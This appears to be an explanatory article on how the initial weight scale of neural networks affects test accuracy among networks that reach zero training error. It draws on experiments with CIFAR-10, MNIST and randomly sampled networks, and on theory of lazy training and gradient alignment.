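# How the scale of a neural network's initial weights affects its test performance when training error is equal

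## What initial weight scale is and why equal training error leaves test error open

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. The initial weight scale is the typical size of the starting weights, and engineers choose it. Networks with the same architecture and training data can all fit that data perfectly and still make very different numbers of mistakes on new data. The initial weight scale can contribute to this difference.

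### Training error, test error and loss

Much of the evidence comes from image classification. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark, has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A network's training error is the fraction of training images it misclassifies. In use, people care about the probability that it misclassifies a new image from the same source, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls the true risk. Researchers can't calculate the true risk because they don't know the distribution the images come from, so they estimate it by the test error, the fraction of images kept out of training that the network misclassifies.

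Classification error is hard to minimise directly because a tiny change in one weight usually changes no predicted class. Training therefore minimises a smoother quantity, the loss. Under cross-entropy loss, the network produces one number z_i for each class, and the softmax formula p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j) turns these numbers into probabilities. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability for the correct class. Squared loss is the squared distance between the outputs and a target with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Under either loss, the predicted class is the one with the largest output.

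Gradient descent lowers the loss L by repeating the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L(θ) is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, which takes much less computation than a pass over the whole training set.

### Why so many solutions reach zero training error

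A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit its training set in many different ways. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained such a network, with about 1.65 million parameters, to classify CIFAR-10 images. They used no weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights during training) or any other explicit method of improving generalisation. The network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same architecture again. It still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

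That experiment changes the data, so on its own it does not show that one problem can have both a good and a bad solution. A theorem in the same paper comes closer. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise, can fit any labelling of n examples with d input values each if it has 2n + d parameters. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so about 123,000 parameters would be enough to classify all 50,000 training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. Training does not normally find this solution, but zero training error cannot be the reason, because this solution has zero training error too.

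Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a linear model with two weights and one training point, whose input is (1, 2) and whose target is 1. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit it exactly, including (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.5). On a new input (1, 0), the first pair outputs 0.2 and the second outputs 0.

The starting point determines which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. In this model every gradient points along the training input (1, 2), so the weights can move only along that line. From (0, 0) they end at (0.2, 0.4). From (2, −1) they end at (2.2, −0.6), and from (4, −2), which is the same start at twice the scale, they end at (4.2, −1.6). All three endpoints have zero training error, yet their outputs on the new input are 0.2, 2.2 and 4.2. Real networks are not linear in their weights, so it is harder to say how far this behaviour carries over to them.

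Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training procedure and its starting point to favour some interpolating solutions over others, with no penalty added to the loss. An interpolating solution fits every training example. Zhao warns against taking the word "regularisation" as a guarantee of good generalisation. Whether the preference helps depends on the data and the architecture.

### How engineers choose σ

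The usual method draws each initial weight independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The two standard ways to choose σ were both meant to make deep networks trainable at all.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived the rule now common for ReLU networks. A unit with n inputs adds up n products of a weight and an input, so the variance of its sum is n × σ² × (the mean square of its inputs). Those inputs have just passed through ReLU units, which set the negative half to zero and so halve the mean square. From one layer to the next, then, the variance of the signal changes by a factor of ½nσ². Setting that factor to 1 keeps the signal steady and gives

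σ = √(2/n).

For a layer with 512 inputs, the recommended value is σ = √(2/512) = 0.0625. Departures from this value compound with depth. At σ = 0.125, the typical signal doubles at each layer and is 1,024 times too large after ten layers. At half the recommended value, it is 1,024 times too small. Kaiming He and colleagues used this compounding to explain why some deeper networks stalled with the fixed σ of 0.01 that engineers had been using. In a network with ten convolutional layers, that σ made the gradient reaching the early layers about 17,000 times smaller than under the new rule.

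The older rule comes from Glorot and Bengio (2010), *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*. Keeping the signal the same size as it moves forward through the network requires a weight variance of 1/n_in, and keeping the gradient the same size as it moves back requires 1/n_out, where n_in and n_out are the numbers of units on either side of the layer. Glorot and Bengio wanted both, so they proposed 2/(n_in + n_out) as a compromise, which gives σ ≈ 0.044 with 512 units on both sides. They originally used a uniform distribution with that variance, and their derivation ignored the halving by ReLU units.

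Neither derivation involves test error. He et al. compared the two rules on a 14-layer network trained on the ImageNet image collection and found error rates of 33.82% with their own rule and 33.90% with the Glorot rule, with no clear advantage in accuracy for either. A 30-layer network trained under their rule but stalled under the Glorot rule. The defaults therefore indicate a range of σ in which training works, but they don't necessarily give the σ with the lowest test error.

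Both rules make σ shrink as the inverse square root of the layer's width, so a value of σ means little without the width. A σ of 0.05 is slightly below the He value for a layer with 512 inputs, but more than twice the He value for a convolutional layer with 3×3 filters and 512 input channels, because each of its units has 4,608 inputs.

### Three things that papers call scale

Papers on "the scale of initialisation" vary different quantities. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur, 2020) varied the standard deviation σ of the first layer's initial weights in a two-layer network and kept the second layer at its Glorot default. *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (Liao, Miranda and colleagues, 2018) varied the standard deviation across whole networks, which amounts to a common multiplier on the layers. *On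 Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) also studied a multiplier α on the network's output, which does not change the initial weights and stays in place throughout training.

A property called homogeneity lets us translate between them. Doubling the input of a ReLU unit doubles its output, so in a ReLU network without biases (constants added to a unit's sum), doubling the weights of one layer doubles the final output. Doubling the weights of all L layers multiplies the final output by 2^L, or 32 for a five-layer network. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, write the general form as Φ(cθ; x) = c^L Φ(θ; x) for any positive c, where Φ is the network's output on input x.

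Two ways of scaling a network can give the same starting outputs and still lead to different training. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling the first layer's weights gives exactly the same starting function as doubling the output multiplier. But doubling the multiplier also doubles how strongly the output responds to a small change in any weight, while doubling the first layer's weights does this only for the second layer's weights. The first layer's weights are then twice as large, but the output is no more sensitive to a given change in them than before.

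### Why scale should matter at all

The effect of initial scale on test performance seems puzzling in a homogeneous network, where multiplying all the weights by a positive number scales all the outputs equally. If every output is 32 times larger, the largest output is still the largest, so no predicted class changes. The classification depends only on the direction of the weights, taken together as one long vector. Two networks whose starting weights differ only by a common positive multiplier are therefore the same classifier before training.

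Mehta and colleagues attribute the effect of scale to the loss, which is not homogeneous. With ten classes and starting outputs close to zero, softmax gives each class a probability of about 0.1, and the gradient with respect to the outputs is about −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others. The gradients from all images of a given class therefore push the outputs in the same direction. If the starting outputs are very large, softmax gives nearly all the probability to a single class, more or less at random. Images that happen to be classified correctly then contribute almost no gradient, and the gradients from the rest push against whichever wrong class received the most probability. Squared loss has a similar asymmetry, since its gradient is the output minus the target, and large random outputs swamp the target.

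A second effect is that as the starting weights grow, the gradients become small relative to them, and Mehta and colleagues argue that SGD then fails to correct the scale during training. Together, the two effects explain how two identical classifiers can follow different paths to zero training error. They do not establish that starting from large weights must lead to worse test performance, which has to be tested by experiment.

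### Equal error and equal loss

"Equal training error" must be defined precisely, because networks with the same classification error can have different losses. Suppose a network with two classes outputs 2 for the correct class and 1 for the other. Its prediction is correct, and its cross-entropy loss is about 0.31. Multiplying both outputs by 32 leaves the prediction unchanged but reduces the loss to about 10⁻¹⁴.

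This matters most after a network has fitted its data. Lyu and Li note that a total cross-entropy loss below ln 2, about 0.69, guarantees 100% training accuracy. The loss can keep falling indefinitely after that, because larger weights raise the probability the network assigns to correct answers. In one of their runs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. The loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ after 9,000 passes through the data, although classification error had been zero for most of that time.

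Matching the training loss does not make the comparison fully fair, because the loss also depends on the scale of the final weights. Liao and colleagues write the output of a ReLU network as the product of its layers' norms (overall weight sizes) times the output of a network whose layers all have norm 1. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, raising the norms drives the loss towards zero without changing any prediction, including those on test images. Rescaling a fitted network without biases can therefore lower its training loss without changing its test error. This is also part of the reason for treating weight norms as a measure of capacity, an idea with its own body of evidence.

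When training stops also matters. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that, for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, the direction of the weights keeps changing after training error reaches zero and converges very slowly. Further training can therefore help even while the loss on held-out data is rising, and two networks at zero classification error may be at different points in this process. Squared loss reduces this ambiguity because near-zero loss means that the outputs on the training examples are close to their targets, so growing confidence cannot lower the loss any further. It still doesn't determine the network's outputs between those examples.

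### Lazy training and feature learning

Much of the theory of initial scale concerns how far the weights move during training. In lazy training, they move so little relative to their size that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, so its output changes almost in proportion to the change in the weights. Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying the output by a large factor can put essentially any smooth model in this regime, provided its starting output is close to zero.

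Feature learning, also called the rich regime, is training in which the hidden layers' response to a given input changes to suit the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the divide between feature learning and lazy training, and its dependence on initial scale, as a central finding of work on very wide networks. Scaling the network's output down promotes feature learning, and scaling it up tends to produce lazy training.

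For a homogeneous network, multiplying all the starting weights by λ has the same effect on Chizat and colleagues' laziness criterion as multiplying α by λ^L. Their result again requires the starting output to stay bounded. Raising σ alone breaks this condition, because the random starting output grows with the weights. An experiment that raises only σ therefore changes both how far the features can move and how large a random function training has to correct.

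## Image-classification experiments that change only the initial scale

The simplest test of initial scale is to train the same network on the same images several times, changing only σ, and compare the runs that reach zero training error. Liao and colleagues did this in 2018 with a small convolutional network, and Mehta and colleagues did it in 2020 with an even simpler network. Both found that larger initial weights led to worse test performance, and Mehta and colleagues also tried to explain why.

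### A convolutional network with batch normalisation

Two networks with the same architecture, settings and training loss usually differ a little in test error, because SGD is random and can end at different solutions. Liao and colleagues looked for ways to make these differences larger. Their main network had four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and a final layer connected to all the resulting values. It had about 189,000 parameters, and they trained it on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, drawing the initial weights with different standard deviations. Every network reached zero training error, but test performance got worse as the standard deviation grew. The same happened on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

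Liao and colleagues also worsened the starting point without changing σ. They first trained the network for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) with some of the labels swapped at random, and then for 80 epochs on the correct labels. The more labels they had swapped, the worse the final network did on test images, again with zero training error. From each network's saved states, they picked the one whose training loss was closest to 0.006, and the σ experiment used the same settings. The worse networks are therefore unlikely to have simply fitted the training data less closely. They then used these networks to test whether a normalised training loss predicts test loss.

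Batch normalisation makes the σ result harder to interpret. During training, it shifts and rescales the sum computed by each unit to have mean zero and variance one over the current batch. Doubling all the weights in a normalised layer doesn't change the network's output, because the rescaling cancels the doubling. A larger σ in such a layer therefore can't harm test performance by making the initial outputs larger.

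A larger initial scale can slow a layer's training even when it doesn't change the layer's output. If multiplying the weights by c leaves the output unchanged, the gradient at the larger weights is c times smaller, so each SGD step changes the weights by c² times less relative to their size. Doubling the initial scale σ therefore cuts the relative change per step to a quarter. This slowdown may explain more of the harm that Liao and colleagues observed than large random outputs do, but their experiment does not separate the two effects.

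*Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019), a later paper from the same group, reports the same pattern for three-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Networks with different initialisations reached zero training error but had different test errors.

### A two-layer network with one layer's scale varied

Mehta and colleagues used a network simple enough to analyse. Its output is

z(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x),

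where x holds the 3,072 pixel values of an image, W₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights, φ is the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its sum, and W₂ is the matrix of second-layer weights. With 1,024 hidden units and ten classes the network has about 3.2 million weights. It has no biases.

Mehta and colleagues trained it by SGD without momentum, with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 256 images. They used no weight decay or other explicit regulariser, and in most experiments they trained until the network classified every training image correctly. Between runs they changed only the standard deviation σ of W₁, usually by factors of ten. The He value for a layer with 3,072 inputs is about 0.026. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. SVHN consists of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, with 73,257 training and 26,032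 test images.

The effect of σ on test accuracy depended on the activation function. With φ = sin, training accuracy stayed perfect as σ rose, but test accuracy fell to chance (10% on CIFAR-10). Mehta and colleagues call this extreme memorisation, and they observed it on all three datasets. With ReLU units, test accuracy fell less and then levelled off.

### Why sine networks can fall to chance

The vector φ(W₁x) is the network's hidden representation of image x. The inner product of two such vectors measures how similar the hidden layer makes two images. For sine units, Mehta and colleagues bound the size of its expected value at initialisation by

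h · exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2),

where h is the number of hidden units and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two images. At distance 1, the exponential is 0.61 for σ = 1 and 0.011 for σ = 3.

The formula comes from a little trigonometry. Let a and b be the sums that one hidden unit computes for the two images. The unit contributes sin(a)sin(b) to the inner product, which equals ½[cos(a − b) − cos(a + b)]. Since the weights are Gaussian, a − b is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖x − x′‖, and the average cosine of a Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation s is exp(−s²/2). Adding up the units gives the exact expected similarity:

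(h/2) · [exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2) − exp(−σ²‖x + x′‖²/2)].

Mehta and colleagues state their bound for any two inputs, but the exact expression shows that it doesn't hold for every pair. It holds when the inner product of x and x′ is not negative, which is always true if pixel values run from 0 to 1. It can fail when x′ is close to −x, because sin(−a) = −sin(a) makes the two representations nearly opposite. This doesn't affect the main conclusion, since few pairs of photographs are nearly each other's negatives.

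For real images, the decline is very steep. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and two images differ by 0.1 at each of the 3,072 values, which puts them 5.5 apart. The exponential is 0.99 at the He value of σ and about 2 × 10⁻⁷ at σ = 1. At σ = 1, this difference typically shifts a unit's sum by several radians, a large part of the sine function's cycle of about 6.3, so even similar images get unrelated representations.

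Unrelated representations lead to memorisation because of how SGD updates the second layer. The gradient of W₂ on a training image is the output error times the image's hidden representation, so an update on one image changes the output on another in proportion to how similar their representations are. When that similarity is close to zero, SGD has to fit each training image more or less separately, and what it learns from one picture of a cat does not help it classify another. A test image's representation is also unrelated to those of the training images, so training leaves the network's answer on it close to random.

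This explanation assumes that the first layer's weights stay near their initial values, because otherwise training could make the representations similar again. In support of this assumption, Mehta and colleagues found that the first layer's gradients became smaller relative to its weights as σ rose.

### Measuring agreement between gradients

To test this idea more widely, Mehta and colleagues defined a measure of how far the training examples push the weights in the same direction. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on example i. Their gradient alignment is

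Ω = (mean of ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ over pairs i ≠ j) / (mean of ‖g_i‖)²,

where ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ is the inner product. They compute it separately for the examples of each class and average over the classes. It equals 1 if all the gradients in a class are identical and 0 if they are all at right angles.

Ω differs from an average cosine in its denominator. An average cosine weights every example equally, even those the network already fits, whose gradients are close to zero. Ω gives those examples little weight, so it better reflects what the next update will do. Mehta and colleagues also tried an earlier measure, gradient diversity, which ignores the class labels, but it did not correlate with test performance in their experiments.

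As they raised σ, both alignment and the best test accuracy fell on all three datasets. They also computed alignment from hidden representations, which takes less compute than using gradients. Alignment measured this way rose, as did test accuracy, when they moved from the two-layer network to a small convolutional network and then to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, two much deeper image classifiers. This measure fell when they shuffled the training labels.

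These are correlations across a modest number of settings. They fit the view that disagreement between examples causes poor generalisation, but better features could raise both alignment and accuracy without alignment affecting accuracy.

### Why the loss function matters for ReLU networks

The explanation for sine units does not apply to ReLU units, because multiplying W₁ by c multiplies every ReLU representation by c and leaves the angles between them unchanged. Two images that were similar at small σ are therefore just as similar at large σ, which is why Mehta and colleagues attribute the effect to the loss.

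Their measure, Ω, can quantify the disagreement between gradients that softmax causes. With ten classes, and counting only the gradients with respect to the outputs, Ω is 1 when the starting outputs are near zero. If the starting outputs are instead very large, and the untrained network assigns each image to one of the ten classes at random, one image in ten has no gradient. Each of the others has a gradient of −1 for the correct class and +1 for the assigned class. For two such images from the same class, gradient descent raises the same correct output but usually lowers different wrong ones.

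The average inner product is then 0.9² × (1 + 1/9) = 0.9. The average gradient norm is 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.27, whose square is 1.62, so Ω = 0.9/1.62 ≈ 0.56. The assumption of independent guesses is too simple, since a network will often assign similar images to the same wrong class. Still, the calculation suggests why ReLU networks don't fall all the way to chance. However large the outputs become, the gradients still push the correct class's output in the same direction. Once softmax gives nearly all the probability to one class, raising σ further hardly changes the gradients.

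Mehta and colleagues make the same argument for squared loss and for hinge loss. Hinge loss adds up max(0, Δ + z_i − z_y) over the wrong classes i, where z_y is the output for the correct class and the margin Δ is the lead it needs to have. In each case, rescaling one constant in the loss cancels the growth of the outputs:

| Loss | Output gradients when starting outputs are near zero | Output gradients when starting outputs are very large | Constant to raise along with the outputs |
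|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | Identical within a class | Zero if the prediction is correct; otherwise they depend on which wrong class won | The temperature T, which divides the outputs before softmax |
| Hinge | Identical within a class, since every wrong class is inside the margin | About half the wrong classes contribute, more or less at random | The margin Δ |
| Squared | Close to minus the target, so identical within a class | Mostly the random output itself | The target value for the correct class |

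These corrections restore the gradients at the outputs, but not the whole course of training. Suppose we multiply the first layer of a ReLU network by c and also set T = c. The predicted probabilities and the second layer's updates are then the same as in the original network, but the first layer's weights are c times larger and their gradients are c times smaller. The network therefore trains exactly as the original would if we divided its first layer's learning rate by c². With c = 10, the first layer learns 100 times more slowly. Raising the temperature would remove the disagreement caused by softmax but leave a first layer that barely moves, so it may not restore the original test accuracy.

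For the same reason, the loss function is probably only part of the explanation for ReLU networks. A larger σ hurt under all three losses, but the experiments do not show how much of the harm comes from conflicting gradients and how much from slow learning in the first layer.

### Learning rate, depth and other controls

Mehta and colleagues tested whether a learning rate of 0.01 was unsuitable for large weights. They used networks with sine units and varied the learning rate of the first layer alone. At σ = 1, extreme memorisation persisted over a wide range of rates. Above a certain rate the network no longer reached perfect training accuracy, so no setting they tried both fitted the data and generalised well.

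They also froze the first layer at its initial weights, leaving 10,240 trainable weights on CIFAR-10. That is far fewer than the number of training images, and the network could no longer fit all of them. At large enough σ it still memorised without generalising. This fits the explanation based on unrelated representations, which depends only on the first layer being random. However, runs that fail to fit the training set do not provide a comparison at equal training error.

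With four layers instead of two, sine networks still reached extreme memorisation and ReLU networks still lost test accuracy. The ReLU result also held for hinge loss and squared loss on all three datasets. Training with squared loss diverged when σ was too large, so Mehta and colleagues doubled σ between runs instead of multiplying it by ten.

Networks with linear or sigmoid units showed the same decline, but their results are weaker evidence here. A linear network cannot fit these datasets perfectly. Sigmoid units flatten for large inputs, so their gradients vanish, and Mehta and colleagues stopped the sigmoid runs when at least one of the networks being compared reached perfect training accuracy.

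Because the runs differ only in σ, a difference in test accuracy can be attributed to σ, at least for that training recipe. The design can't isolate the reason, because raising σ in the first layer of a ReLU network has several effects at once. It makes the starting outputs larger, makes the first layer's weights change more slowly relative to their size, and upsets the balance with the second layer, which stays at its Glorot default. Changing σ in every layer would keep the balance but make the starting outputs grow faster as σ increases.

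Mehta and colleagues also used a narrow training recipe, with one batch size, plain SGD and 32 × 32 images, and they reported the learning-rate check only for sine units. An engineer would normally retune the learning rate after changing σ, and might add momentum or weight decay. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) extended the finding beyond two-layer networks to a nine-layer residual network trained by SGD at a low learning rate. Test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest multiplier on the initial weights (0.1) to 58.6% with the largest (2.5), while training accuracy stayed above 99.5%.

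### What happens at very small σ

Mehta and colleagues found that lowering the initial scale σ below some "sweet spot" no longer improved test accuracy, even though it kept increasing the alignment of the representations. They left the reason as an open question.

At σ = 0 a network with hidden units cannot learn properly, because all the units in a layer start out identical and receive identical updates. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example with four hidden units and two classes of points, a disk and a ring around it. After 3,000 epochs of training from zero weights, the four units were still identical and accuracy was 50.0%. The same network reached 100.0% accuracy from random weights.

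Small random weights break this symmetry, but they can also shrink the signal at each layer until it nearly vanishes, a problem the He rule prevents. In an example from the same textbook, random data passes through 20 layers of tanh units with σ = 0.05. The signal's variance after the last layer was about 3 × 10⁻⁵ with 256 units per layer and 8 × 10⁻²⁸ with 16 units.

Several sweeps over σ have found this lower limit in practice. Han (2025), in *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small ReLU network on MNIST with 25 values of σ between 10⁻⁴ and 10. Training made little progress when σ was about 10⁻³ or less, went smoothly between 0.01 and 0.1, and became unstable above about 1. *Revisiting Initialization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that training converges much more slowly when σ is small and may not converge when σ is large.

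Horii and Has (2025), in *Optimal Initialization Scale for Neural Networks with Locally Quadratic Loss Landscapes*, compared He initialisation with several values of σ, the standard deviation of the initial weights. Their theory assumes the loss is quadratic near the solution and predicts that σ² should match the variance of the trained weights. In a three-layer network on MNIST, averaged over ten runs, the best value was σ = 0.15, which met this condition and gave slightly lower training loss and higher accuracy than He initialisation. He initialisation did best in a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The predicted relationship did not appear in VGG, a deeper convolutional network.

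None of these sweeps holds training error equal. Han trained every network for ten epochs, and the networks of Horii and Has ended with different training losses. When a network with tiny initial weights does badly in these comparisons, it may have reached a poor solution, or it may only need more training.

A very small initial scale can delay training. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, trained a convolutional network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, using the same initial scale σ for every weight. At σ = 0.004 the loss began to fall almost at once, and accuracy rose with it. At σ = 10⁻⁴ the loss stayed for a long time near ln 10 ≈ 2.30, its value when all ten outputs are equal. During that period accuracy rose well above chance, dropped back towards chance, and recovered only when the loss began to fall. Test accuracy followed the same course. Each curve comes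 from a single run, but five runs on MNIST with different random seeds all showed the same rise, drop and recovery.

Gusev and colleagues explain the early rise in accuracy by the small size of the untrained network's random outputs. Training soon adds a signal from the labels that outweighs them and puts the classes in roughly the right order, though the outputs are still too small to affect the loss. A few components of the network then grow much faster than the rest and dominate its predictions, and accuracy falls. In a ReLU network on MNIST, the predictions at the low point were concentrated on very few of the ten classes. Accuracy recovers as other components catch up. Gusev and colleagues proved versions of this account for linear networks and regard it as a working hypothesis for the others.

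If someone stopped training at the low point, small initialisation would seem to have failed, even though the network might later have fit the data. Gusev and colleagues trained for 5,000 updates, or about 13 epochs, in their CIFAR-10 sweep over σ. Their curves therefore show when learning begins, but not which σ gives the best network once all the networks have reached zero training error.

Even when every network is trained to the end, smaller initial weights do not always lead to smaller final weights. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) describes experiments on synthetic data in which all the networks fitted the training set almost exactly, with a mean squared error around 10⁻⁸, but those with larger initial weights ended with markedly smaller final weights. The networks with small initial weights had lined up their units in too few directions early in training and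 could not separate them again, so they ended in a local rather than the global minimum of the regularised loss, which adds a penalty on weight size. These experiments measured the size of the weights, not test error.

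## Randomly sampled networks as a control for the effect of training

Experiments that vary only the initial scale σ show that it affects test accuracy, but they don't show how well the architecture would do without training. Some architectures might generalise well with almost any weights that fit the data. To measure this, researchers draw random weights instead of training the network, repeat until the network fits the training set, and then test it.

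### How guess and check works

Guess and check draws every weight from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform distribution on [−1, 1], and tests the resulting network on the training images. If the network gets any image wrong, the procedure discards the weights and draws again. The networks it keeps are a random sample of those with zero training error, and their mean test accuracy is a baseline for judging the effect of SGD.

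In a ReLU network without biases, σ has no effect on this baseline, because scaling a layer's weights doesn't change the predicted class. Every network drawn at scale σ therefore has a counterpart at scale 5σ that makes the same predictions and has the same training and test error. If test accuracy after SGD depends on σ, that dependence must come from training.

This argument covers classification but not regression, where the outputs must match target values. It also fails for sine units, which are not homogeneous. Biases break it too, though perhaps only slightly in practice.

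The main drawback of guess and check is the number of networks it has to sample. A classifier that picks between two classes at random labels 16 images correctly once in 65,536 tries, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, even 16 images would take about 10¹⁶ tries. A real network's outputs on different images are not independent, but the number of tries still grows exponentially with the number of images. Experiments have therefore used two classes and usually no more than 32 training images, though one used up to 128 for an easy pair of digits.

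### The case that architecture explains most of generalisation

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (ICLR 2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used guess and check to test whether good generalisation depends on gradient descent. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, on 2 to 32 images to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They showed that the network could classify every training image correctly and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so fitting the training data did not guarantee good generalisation.

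They drew the weights uniformly from [−1, 1]. Before computing the loss, they rescaled each layer to a standard norm so that the size of the weights wouldn't affect it. They then grouped the networks by this normalised loss and compared test accuracy within each group. Sampled and SGD-trained networks performed about equally well. From this they proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill much more of the weight space than those that don't. On this view, SGD finds settings that generalise well mainly because they make up most of the settings that fit the training data.

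However, comparing networks at equal normalised loss can hide a benefit of training. A low normalised loss means the network separates the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of its weights. If SGD helps by finding such networks, a comparison within loss groups will not show that benefit. In slides about the paper, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the grouping, because most sampled networks have higher losses.

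They also tried pattern search, which changes one weight at a time and uses no gradients, on larger training sets. It generalised about as well as SGD. But they note that this result does not directly support the volume hypothesis, because pattern search does not draw networks at random.

### What happens when the initial scale changes

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with different distributions of initial weights. Their main experiment used LeNet with 16 MNIST training images, eight 0s and eight 7s, and 2,008 test images. For each distribution, they collected 2,000 randomly sampled networks and 2,000 SGD-trained networks, all with 100% training accuracy. SGD ran for 60 epochs (480 updates) with batches of two images, a fixed learning rate and no weight decay.

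With weights drawn from [−1, 1], mean test accuracy was 83.6% for networks trained with SGD and 82.8% for randomly sampled networks. With Kaiming (He) initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of sampled networks hardly changed. The scaling argument does not hold exactly because the networks had biases, but the sampling results suggest that this made little difference.

Peleg and Hein also drew weights from [−0.2, 0.2], and SGD again did much better than it did with [−1, 1]. This comparison tests the effect of σ more cleanly because the two distributions differ only in scale, by a factor of five. They found the same pattern with 4 and 32 training images, with the digits 3 and 5, and with two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

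The range [−1, 1] is very large for this network. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.58, which is between 2 and 6.5 times the He value, depending on which of the full-size LeNet's five layers is considered. These factors multiply across layers, so the starting outputs, ignoring biases, are about 1,100 times larger than under the He rule.

Such large outputs nearly stop training once the network has fitted the data. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct output minus the wrong one. The magnitude of its slope with respect to m is 1/(1 + e^m). When m = 0.1, this is 0.48, so SGD keeps pushing the two outputs apart. When m is 1,100 times larger, at 110, it is about 10⁻⁴⁸. Peleg and Hein tracked the gradients during training and found that SGD from initial weights in [−1, 1] in effect stopped early, leaving the training images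 close to the boundary between the classes.

In another test, training 500 sampled networks with SGD raised their mean test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%, even though these networks, drawn at the Kaiming scale, already fitted the training images. Much of the benefit of SGD can therefore come after training error reaches zero, a stage that large initial weights cut short.

After a single epoch from Kaiming initialisation, SGD networks had normalised losses similar to those of sampled networks, but their test accuracy was higher at the same normalised loss. This suggests that stopping early does not fully explain SGD's advantage, and it counts against the claim that the two kinds of network are equivalent once their losses match.

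These results show that σ can change test accuracy by more than 12 percentage points at zero training error, and that training causes the change. The difference may not be permanent. Raising the learning rate as the loss falls, as Lyu and Li did on MNIST, might recover some of the lost accuracy here.

Chiang and colleagues reported that ungrouped SGD networks do much better than sampled ones, but Peleg and Hein found almost equal averages for the two with the same weight range. The two groups probably differed in how far they continued SGD after fitting the data.

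### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein used the same method to ask why larger networks often generalise better. They varied the width of LeNet on MNIST, from 269 parameters to the full network's 43,746. They also tested a fully connected network and a small residual network. SGD started from Kaiming initialisation, so σ shrank as the layers grew wider.

Wider networks did better after SGD, but sampled networks performed about the same at every width, apart from a small gain among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. Width also had little effect on the probability that a random network fitted the training images. Peleg and Hein concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Chiang and colleagues had found that sampled networks also improve with width, but Peleg and Hein attribute that result to how the earlier study normalised the loss.

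When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it did much better on test images while still fitting the training set. Weights that generalise well therefore exist in the narrowest network too, but SGD does not find them from a few dozen images.

Depth had the opposite effect. Sampled networks did worse as Peleg and Hein added layers, and SGD networks did worse or stayed the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training images by chance. Since sampling and SGD gave similar trends, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They limit this conclusion to very small training sets, because deeper networks often do better with plentiful data.

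These findings separate effects that the initial scale σ could change from effects it could not. If the benefit of width comes from SGD, it may depend on a suitable σ, so an experiment that widened the network but kept σ fixed could miss the benefit.

### Why random solutions can generalise

A sampled network with 82.8% test accuracy still does far better than the 50% expected from guessing, even though it was fitted to only 16 images and without gradients. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that sampled networks usually generalise if a much narrower "teacher" network could label all the data correctly.

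Let p be the probability that one random draw computes the same function as the teacher. Such a draw always fits the training set, so guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average. In effect, it chooses from a list of about 1/p networks drawn without looking at the data. A network with a true error rate above ε fits N independent examples with probability at most e^(−εN). With enough examples, it is unlikely that any bad network on the list fits them all. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that the sampled network has an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

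N > [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε.

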